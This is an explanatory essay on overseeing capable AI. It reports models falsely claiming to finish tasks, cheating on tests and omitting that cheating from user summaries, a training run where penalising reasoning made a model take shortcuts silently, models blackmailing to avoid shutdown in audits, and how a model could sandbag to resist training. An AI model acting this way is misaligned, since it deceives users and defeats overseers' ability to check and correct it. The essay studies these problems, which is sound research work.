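A related problem is that OpenAI's models sometimes claim to have completed tasks when they haven't. When Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have completed it. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that the figure for GPT-5.4 was 7%. Comparing GPT-5.5's 29% with Opus 4.7's 45% doesn't show which model is more honest, because the 29% is a rate of false reports and the 45% is a rate of attempts to cheat.

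The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated more than any other public model that the evaluation organisation METR had tested. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* describes how the model exploited faults in the test setup, extracted solutions it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* also reports that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding work.

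GPT-5.6 Sol provides better evidence of intent than the earlier cases. According to the news site Forkast, it often left its cheating out of the summary for the user, while calling the same conduct cheating in its written reasoning, the text that a model produces before its answer. That label shows that the model recognised the cheating, so the omission was deception about the work, but it does not establish that the model was scheming. Training may have taught it that summaries score better without unflattering facts, and a model can learn that without having a further objective to hide.

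In December 2026, Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Greenblatt expected this kind of improvement in behaviour that developers can see and measure. But measured cheating can fall either because models cheat less or because they leave fewer signs of it.

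### A penalty on what the judge can see

Google found an example of the second. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning to find out how a model arrived at its answer, and it often shows when a model is about to exploit a faulty test.

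The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. During training, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who looked only at the words would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

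If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Only the first means losing whatever reward the shortcut earned, so reinforcement learning favours taking the shortcut silently. The model does not need to plan to conceal anything, just as the model in the example of the three answers did not need to want to mislead the company.

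Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. So it was probably the penalty, not practice alone, that made the model stop mentioning its shortcuts. Lack of ability explains little, since the model could mention them at the start. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

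An automatic penalty created the incentive in this case, but human judges create the same one whenever they can see the signs of a fault better than the fault itself. If raters mark down reports that admit to problems, a model can improve its score by fixing the problems or by not reporting them, and not reporting them is usually easier when the raters can't check the work.

### Wentworth's objection to scoring by approval

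Wentworth raised a general version of this worry in 2021, in reply to Cotra's proposal that researchers practise on models that know more than their supervisors. He expected any such project that measured its success entirely by human feedback to be useless at best, because its results would look good without being good. He also expected these projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations and to attract investors, who are human judges too.

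Wentworth made an exception for Cotra's plan, now known as sandwiching, to keep the experts aside until the final check. He considered this the most promising idea, but thought there was an 80% chance that the problem could not be solved in general without major conceptual progress. He compared it to the problem facing a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who does not know what the owner wants. People have had this problem for centuries, and he thought that such a pair still usually writes a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert.

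Cotra agreed that work that only looks good was a major danger, and that the experts must have no part in the training. She disagreed about the demonstrations because she thought a success at sandwiching would impress machine learning researchers more than further training on human feedback would. Wentworth answered that looking impressive is much easier than solving a hard problem, so if nobody solved it, the most impressive results would be those that avoided it. Cotra did not think failure was the likely outcome. Few people had tried, and nobody knew whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard.

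The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports Wentworth on measurement, because a developer who recorded only approval would have counted three successes out of three. But training on human preferences can improve accuracy as well as appearances. In the corrected run by Chandna and colleagues, a reward model built from ordinary users' preferences made the answers more accurate once it had access to the story. What the judge knows makes a large difference. Chandna and colleagues could tell that the answers had improved only because they had the correct answers for comparison.

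### What simple training fixes have removed

The best evidence that developers can correct models' bad habits comes from Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Leike was worried at the start of 2025 because Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on test cases, OpenAI's o3 frequently lied, and most of the heavily trained models of the time would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

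Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits. An AI auditor receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A second AI system then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

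Anthropic used simple remedies for blackmail and similar conduct by models acting as agents. It added some examples of good behaviour, new situations for reinforcement learning and artificial data for the reward model. The rate of such conduct was essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Leike concludes that, at least for Anthropic's models, awareness of being tested explains only a small part of the improvement. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. After Anthropic removed that data, the model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned.

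All of this concerns conduct that a reader can recognise as wrong. An AI judge can mark down a record containing a blackmail threat without knowing the answer to a difficult question, and developers can easily write examples of what the model should have done instead. Opus 4.5, the best of Anthropic's models in these audits, was also one of the two that Greenblatt found overselling their work, and it cheated on 45% of the impossible coding tasks. The audits and Greenblatt's experience can both be accurate, because the audits mostly test whether a model does something plainly harmful, while he complains about work whose faults are hard to see.

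Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team's scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. The team does not know why, but its best guess is that reasoning at length does not help on the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers, which would leave its methods with little to improve.

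## How much superhuman work can be checked without human judgement?

A mechanical check can replace a human judge for some very difficult work. People can then find out whether an answer is right without having to follow it, and a model gains nothing by making a wrong answer convincing. Mathematics has the most reliable check of this kind. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems, some with proofs that hardly anyone had read.

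### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. The check goes down to the foundations of mathematics, which takes too many steps to do by hand (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

A person or an AI system first has to write the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, where every term has an exact definition. One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof starts from two even numbers, a + a and b + b, and has to supply a number whose double is their sum. That number is a + b, because (a + b) + (a + b) equals (a + a) + (b + b). The proof must also derive this equation from rules of addition that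 have proofs of their own, and Lean rejects the whole proof if one step is missing.

Writing such proofs used to take people years. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. Its formal proof took about 20 years of human work. AI systems can now do the translation. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days.

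People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of one that doesn't in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is that, for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's short Lean version looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when a, b and c are all 0.

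That slip is harmless, because Lean should reject any proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If the Lean version had an extra condition that no numbers can meet, it would be true only because it covered no cases, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

Checking the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions behind its statement fill about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a badly run rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

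Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to the Xena post, of 290 theorems with such code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

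### From one post to 17 million lines

The results of 2026 differ greatly in how much work a human must do to check them. In July Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a formula that fits into one post on X. The conjecture was that a polynomial map can always be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the counterexample, a map in three dimensions whose determinant is always −2 but which sends several points to the same place. Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can confirm both facts.

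OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture took more work to check. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, condensed it into a short version that they verified themselves.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, together with a formal check. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from any corner to any other. A cube, for example, has six sides in three dimensions and a diameter of three. The conjecture held that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. The disproof constructs polytopes whose diameters outgrow every polynomial. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False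 and Other Big News*, recalls running a collective online project on the question in 2010, which did not settle it.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Huiberts had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. This trust is reasonable if somebody has checked that the formal statement matches the conjecture, which is much quicker than reading the proof. Kalai reports that experts are planning an online seminar to study the new results, so in this case people will come to understand the proof after Lean has checked it.

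A certificate doesn't show whether the theorem answers a useful question. The conjecture mattered partly because of the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems. In its textbook form, the method moves along the edges of a polytope, so it can be fast in every case only if short routes exist. Huiberts points out that real software works differently. For example, it usually perturbs the problem slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that versions of the method that do this are fast. The disproof is correct, but it is of little use to a company that wants faster software.

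The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on its formal check more than any of these. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859, and it limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

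A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same raw proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

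Using several checkers guards against bugs in Lean itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small component that must approve every proof, and in other checkers. AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether a model might exploit one instead of writing the proof, which would be reward hacking against the checker. Breitner had not seen a model do this unless somebody asked it to, but still wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

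The communities certified the classical hypothesis, but Torres describes Alpöge's release as a proof of the stronger, generalised hypothesis. Anyone who relies on the stronger result needs to know that somebody has checked its formal statement too.

### Tests, games and experiments

Developers can also use mechanical checks as rewards in training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main kinds. A program can compare a model's final answer with a known solution, run its code against tests, check its proof or record whether it won a game. Such training can take a model past human ability, as it did with AlphaGo Zero.

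Each of these signals covers only part of what people want. Comparing final answers gives full reward to a right number reached through two errors that cancel out. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a million tests would cover about one in 18 trillion of them.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a website like Instagram as an example of something that takes engineers years to build but that people can check quickly. A visitor can quickly check the parts of the site they see, but not whether a stranger could read private messages or whether next year's engineers will be able to change the code.

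Winning is a complete measure of success in chess or Go because the rules define success and nothing outside the game counts. In most work, effects outside the measured result also matter. For example, a model rewarded for a simulated company's first-year profit can score well by cancelling all maintenance. A longer simulation would show the damage only if its designers had included machines that wear out.

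No argument, however persuasive, can change the result of an experiment. But experiments are often slow, and they show only what someone chose to measure. A drug trial that measures blood pressure for 12 weeks cannot reveal a harm that appears after five years, and it may miss an immediate side effect that nobody thought to record. Extending the trial to five years would help patients but make it far too slow to use as a reward in training.

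### Whether checking is easier than producing

Where no mechanical check exists, people may still be able to judge work they could not have done. Leike considers it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. A buyer can choose between two smartphones without being able to build either, and spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in. He accepts exceptions such as cryptography, where it is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption. He is concerned with whether the principle holds for work that people care about, and he thinks it does for academic research.

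Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking seems easier than generating because people think of NP, a special class of problems whose solutions are, roughly speaking, easy to check. Solving a set of equations may be hard, for example, but anyone can check a solution by substituting it back in. Outside NP, checking can be harder than generating. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one line that prints a word, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop.

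One critic replied that an employer does not have to deal with every possible program. If it is not obvious that a program stops, the employer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. The employer can also ask for evidence. For example, checking that a number with hundreds of digits is the product of exactly two primes can take an enormous amount of computing, but a computer can confirm it almost at once if it is given the two primes. A Lean proof is the extreme case, because it contains all the evidence the checker needs.

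Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when the checker has to rule out every possible fault and someone may be trying to hide one. Training an AI on approval can create much the same difficulty even when nothing is being hidden on purpose, because the errors that survive training are the ones that judges tend to miss.

A mathematical proof fits Leike's principle very well. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, and checking the formal proof took about a day. Even when a proof is written in ordinary prose, finding errors in it can be easier than writing it. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, and that readers using AI models reported problems within hours.

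In a security review, the principle holds for each fault but not for the program as a whole. If a reviewer claims that a certain input lets an attacker in, anyone can try that input. Confirming that no such input exists is much harder. If a program has ten security holes and a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten is only about 35%, and an attacker needs just one that the reviewer missed. Proof checkers can establish that a program meets a formal specification, but writing down everything that "secure" should mean may be as much work as writing the program.

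The critic thought such faults support Leike's position, because AI systems can search for them and people can confirm what the systems find. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that people could not recognise even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth replied that such vulnerabilities would mostly go unnoticed, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. This is a fair point, but it does not show that they are common.

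A policy plan is the hardest of the three to check. If an AI system drafts a ten-year plan to reduce youth unemployment, officials can check its arithmetic, and a trial in a few towns may show what happens in the first year or two. But they can't compare how the whole country would fare with and without the plan. Pointing out faults also helps less than it does with code. A critic may object that employers will cut older workers' hours, but confirming that takes much the same knowledge of the economy as writing the plan did. Even people who agreed on the effects might disagree about whether helping young people justified the harm to older workers.

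Wentworth is therefore right that checking work is not always easier than doing it, and Leike does not claim that it is. Leike's principle works best where a critic can point to a fault and others can confirm it without relying on the critic's expertise. People can confirm many faults in proofs and code this way, but far fewer in long-term plans.

### Whether skill at checkable work carries over

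If training on crisp tasks also made models good at fuzzy ones, developers would need far fewer human judgements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February 2026 that such training will generalise as developers include a broader range of tasks. Some carry-over is plausible, because a model that practises long proofs has to notice contradictions and backtrack when an approach fails, and a legal argument or a research plan requires the same skills.

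Models trained heavily on mathematics and code also write well, but this may not support Amodei. Bowkis and colleagues attribute the skill to usable human ratings, and if they are right, it is no reason to expect good work on tasks where people's ratings are wrong.

According to anecdotal reports, models do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. This may be because skill carries over poorly to those tasks, but there are other possible reasons. For example, a human grader may mark a program down for being impossible to maintain when an automatic test would pass it. In either case, standard benchmarks are likely to overstate how well models do at long, realistic work, because they seldom include tasks that are hard to grade.

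A model might also carry a skill over to a new kind of task without using it there. For example, it could learn from mathematics to weigh evidence carefully, but still write the policy plan its raters will like if it is rewarded for their approval. The model would be more capable, but the gap between what it could do and what it does would be wider.

A direct test would be to train a model only on crisp tasks and then, before training it on any human ratings, measure it on fuzzy tasks that have reliable answers. Leike's team has some such tasks, and its best guess is that reasoning at length does not help on them, which is some evidence against Amodei's view.

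### More ideas than tests

Even where a reliable check exists, there may not be enough capacity to run it on everything. If AI makes it easier to come up with hypotheses, the bottleneck in research can move to testing them, and the backlog can grow faster even if AI speeds up testing too. Suppose a laboratory has 10 ideas a month and tests 8 of them, so its backlog grows by 2 a month. If AI raises the ideas to 20 and the tests to 12, the backlog grows by 8 a month. Somebody then has to judge which 12 ideas to test, because the laboratory doesn't have time to test all 20 and find out which are right.

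## How can anyone tell whether a model is doing its best?

A bad answer doesn't prove that a model can do no better, because a different prompt or a little more training might have brought out a better one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that inability is hard to establish because, however many prompts a tester has tried, another one might work.

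They say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt does not supply the ability itself. For example, it could ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. An ability is hidden from a developer who does not know any prompt that brings it out.

### A test for misalignment

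OpenAI made an early attempt to turn this idea into a test when it built Codex, a version of GPT trained further on code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) calls a model misaligned if it gives output B when the user would prefer output A, despite being able both to give A and to distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A model that cannot tell a stray instruction from a real one therefore does not count as misaligned when it confuses them.

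The ability may be latent. A model still has it if better prompts can bring it out, or if further training can do so with far less data than pretraining used, as long as the method draws on what the model has already learned. One can also infer that a model has an ability if it can do another task that requires it.

The experiment used 158 short programming problems. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Before each new problem, they showed Codex three solved examples, all correct or all buggy, or no examples. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

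Codex had learned to continue text the way similar text on GitHub continues, and sloppy code usually follows sloppy code. A larger model is probably better at recognising sloppy code, and so at imitating it. The same model did better on the same problems when it was shown correct examples, so it was capable of better code than it wrote after sloppy ones.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker, because the researchers simply assumed that Codex could easily learn to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy examples were so unusual that Codex was unable to write good code after seeing them. They thought this unlikely, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code.

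The result depends on tests that could tell good programs from bad ones. It shows that Codex could do at least as well as it did after correct examples, but nobody knows how much better it would have done with a prompt the researchers did not think of.

### Under-elicitation, sandbagging and inconsistency

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 exam questions correctly but could answer 90. The cause may be under-elicitation, meaning the developer has not drawn out the model's full ability. The model may also be holding back deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Or it may be inconsistent, finding the right answer on one attempt and missing it on the next. A developer can treat under-elicitation with better training, but a sandbagging model may resist that training. The developer can sometimes correct for inconsistency without training, by asking each question many times and taking the most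 common answer.

Asking many times also helps to identify inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, divided models' errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose two models answer the same ten four-option questions many times, and both are right 70% of the time. The first always gets the same seven questions right and always picks the same wrong option on each of the other three. The second is right 70% of the time on every question and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Measured by squared distance from the right answer, both models have the same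 total error, but error-incoherence is 0% for the first and 80% for the second. Taking the most common of many answers to each question would raise the second model's score to ten out of ten and leave the first model's at seven.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. This is partly because hard questions take longer, but the pattern also held within single questions. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was about as accurate, but the random share of its errors was clearly larger.

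Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both the easy and the hardest questions. The random share of those errors fell with model size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, because bias fell faster than variance, though this rise is a noisy trend. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some comfort to anyone worried about scheming, but it applies less to work that nobody can judge. The researchers measured bias as distance from the right answer, so they had to choose tasks with known answers, and they believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing on these tasks. They worry that where training rewards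 the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as other errors shrink. The company whose judges prefer polished answers is in that position, because its model will give polished answers more consistently as its other errors shrink.

A developer who doesn't have the right answers can still measure how much a model's answers vary, but a model may give the same wrong answer every time. A model that was hiding an ability could also scatter its mistakes so that they looked like ordinary inconsistency.

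### Can a model hide an ability from its own training?

Joe Carlsmith suggests in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* that training may usually eliminate deliberate underperformance if people can check the results. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do a task it is capable of, as long as people can check whether it has done the task and the model is not wildly superhuman. People don't need to be able to do the task themselves.

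His example, borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman, is a computer that its owners do not know how to hack. A blue banana can appear on its screen only if somebody has hacked it. A model can hack the computer but would rather do anything else. If the hypothesis is true, the owners can probably train the model to produce the banana anyway, because they can see whether the banana is there.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that the knowledge is already in the model, and training can reinforce every success. Shulman contrasts this with a communist spy in the Manhattan Project, who could do good work for the project and still serve the other side. Nobody rewired his brain each time he happened to help the project a little more. Training does something like that to a model, so a hidden motive may not last.

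The main argument against relying on training to reveal what a model can do is that training needs a success to reinforce. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will contain about ten successes, which is enough to begin training. If it succeeds once in a billion, there is only about one chance in 100,000 that 10,000 attempts will contain any. A model can keep its success rate that low by failing deliberately. If the task is to hack a computer and the model's owners cannot do it themselves, they also have no successful example of their own to train the model on.

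Such a model would be taking a risk, because it may not know what its owners can do, especially if other AI systems are helping them. If they have a demonstration, they can train the model on it and perhaps change the motives it was protecting. Carlsmith notes that if this risk deters the model, its uncertainty is preventing the sandbagging, rather than the power of training. A commenter on *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* gives a possible exception. If models had a secret slogan, a model could be extremely confident that no human knew it, and could make its own chance of ever producing it negligible. The commenter had no idea whether this was realistic.

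Carlsmith is "pretty unsure" whether the hypothesis is true. He thinks it matters because, if it is true, people could find out which dangerous things a model can do and could get useful safety work even from a model that was working against them. For instance, they could have it search for security holes.

### Models locked with a password

To test how well training recovers hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues first trained models to hide some. The models did a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated the answers of a much weaker model. Without the password, a model with about seven billion parameters would write code like a model with one billion. The researchers then tried to recover the lost performance without using the password. They could measure exactly how much they recovered because they knew how well the model performed with the password.

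On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, in some cases even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

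Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, recovered less of the locked model's ability. The locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own performance with the password, no matter how many demonstrations it received. This is a problem for bringing out superhuman ability, because human demonstrations would also be worse than what the model can do.

The researchers also tried rewards without good demonstrations, which is closer to the blue banana case. The locked model made many attempts, a check marked each one right or wrong, and training reinforced the right ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and to explain what was wrong with faulty code. It worked less well on mathematics because the weak model that the locked model imitated almost never solved the problems, so there were few right answers to reward. Rewards recovered nothing from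 a model locked to produce random text.

These results support Carlsmith's hypothesis where people can demonstrate the task, but only partly where they can just check the result. They also don't cover the hardest part of his question, which concerns scheming models. A scheming model might choose its attempts so that none could earn a reward, whereas a password-locked model follows a simple rule and has no motive to resist training. The hidden abilities may also have been unusually easy to bring out, because the researchers had specially trained the models in those abilities before hiding them. In a smaller experiment, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards.

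Training can also fail to bring out an ability for more ordinary reasons. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a model that does a task best by using a strategy people don't use. Training it to imitate people would make it worse at the task, and a tester could mistake this weaker performance for the limit of its ability.

### Work that nobody can grade

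Carlsmith acknowledges that his argument does not extend to tasks whose results people cannot check. He imagines a misaligned model that could produce many excellent ideas for alignment research but is not motivated to. If people can only reward ideas that look good to them, the model can earn rewards without producing any that work.

The same difficulty arises if the model has no motives at all. Suppose the company in the example of the three answers suspects that its model could do better and trains it harder on the judges' approval. Approval rises towards 90% and then stops because it has reached the limit of what the judges will approve. The company might mistake this for the limit of the model's ability. In the password experiment, the model's performance could be compared with a known best because the developer had deliberately hidden the ability. Developers have no such comparison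 for an ability they did not hide.

Tests written by people have a related weakness, which Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* illustrates with chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have measured chess programs by grading their moves. This would have worked for decades, because grandmasters knew much more than the programs did. By the late 1990s it would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Ten years later, every engine was better than the best humans, and the grandmasters' grades would have been meaningless.

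Chess ratings avoid this problem because they come from game results, which are decided by the rules rather than by people's opinions, so the scale has no ceiling at the level of the best human. Under the usual formula, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, whether both are engines or both are beginners.

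Medicine has no such competition. Suppose doctors have marked 100 cancers in a set of scans, and a model finds all of them as well as 20 early cancers that no doctor can see. By the doctors' labels, 20 of its 120 findings are false alarms, so it scores worse than a model that copies the doctors. Training on those labels would teach it to stop reporting the 20. Manheim points out that the 20 patients may develop visible cancers a year later, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone would go back and check. The problem is worse if the model recommends an unfamiliar treatment, because doctors who think the treatment is wrong will not give it, and nobody will learn that it would have worked.

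### Sandwiching

Sandwiching avoids this difficulty for models that are still worse than the best humans. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra proposes helping people who are worse than the model at a task reach the same judgements as people who are better than the model at it.

One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French. Researchers first train a model with demonstrations and ratings from people fluent in both languages, and its performance becomes the target. They then try to match it with the help of people who speak only one of the languages and have at most a dictionary for the other. Cotra also suggests having people who cannot program supervise a model that writes short programs, and people who know very little economics supervise one that answers economics questions. Supervisors might split the work among themselves, or train models to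 explain technical terms to them.

The target partly solves the problem of the missing password, because the gap between it and what the non-experts achieve shows ability that the model has but their supervision did not bring out. Researchers later turned this comparison into a score, the performance gap recovered (PGR). The target is still only a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because expert training may not bring out everything either.

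In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set out the rules more fully. The non-experts may use the model in any way they like, but they may not get help from experts, including anything experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced that the model is doing the task well. The experts look at the result only after that. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is a method so reliable that non-experts succeed on the first attempt, because with a superhuman model there would be no experts to tell them they had failed.

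Bowman and colleagues also ran the first experiment, at Anthropic, in a simplified form. The tasks were MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of some 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, far too little to read the story. In both tasks, participants could chat with a language model that was often wrong before choosing an answer. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

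| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people alone or the model alone. They learned to trust it on facts and distrust its arithmetic and long arguments. On MMLU, some asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation each time, so that its earlier answers could not affect later ones. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the story.

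Bowman and colleagues treat the improvement as initial evidence that the model was misaligned, in the sense that it had knowledge it did not use when asked directly. On MMLU, however, pooled knowledge could explain the whole improvement. If anyone who does not know an answer guesses among the four options, a score of 57.2% means knowing about 43% of the answers. If the people and the model know unrelated things, together they know about 67%, and guessing the rest gives a score of about 76%, almost exactly their actual score. Recognising which of them knew the answer would be a real success of supervision, but it would not require the model to have any hidden ability. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, somewhat less than the actual 77%.

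The experiment was easier than full sandwiching in several ways. It used answer keys instead of experts, and nobody retrained the model. Participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which methods worked. Even so, their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the assisted questions. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best participant on each task, who scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, because neither needed the model.

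The most worrying result is that the group's vote was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions when it was as confident as the scale allowed. Participants sometimes believed false claims that the model made confidently, because they knew too little to check them. In real use there would be no answer key, and these people would have stopped checking without finding their errors.

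### The lawyer, and the step above expert level

Wentworth objects to sandwiching as a whole, comparing the non-expert to a business owner who knows no law and the model to the lawyer the owner has to rely on. If centuries of practice have not solved the owner's problem, a few experiments with language models seem unlikely to do better. Wentworth sees the same difficulty when a product designer who knows little about programming works with an engineer who does not understand what the designer wants.

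Cotra accepted that sandwiching might be hard to solve without new concepts, but thought that trying to solve it could produce them. The comparison between lawyers and models is also weakened by the fact that an owner can erase a model's memory and ask the same question again, question a hundred copies of it separately, or retrain it after a bad contract, none of which is possible with a lawyer. The participants on MMLU routinely did the first of these, and it helped them. But these techniques don't tell the owner which legal questions to ask, and Wentworth's main worry is about people who don't know what they need to ask for.

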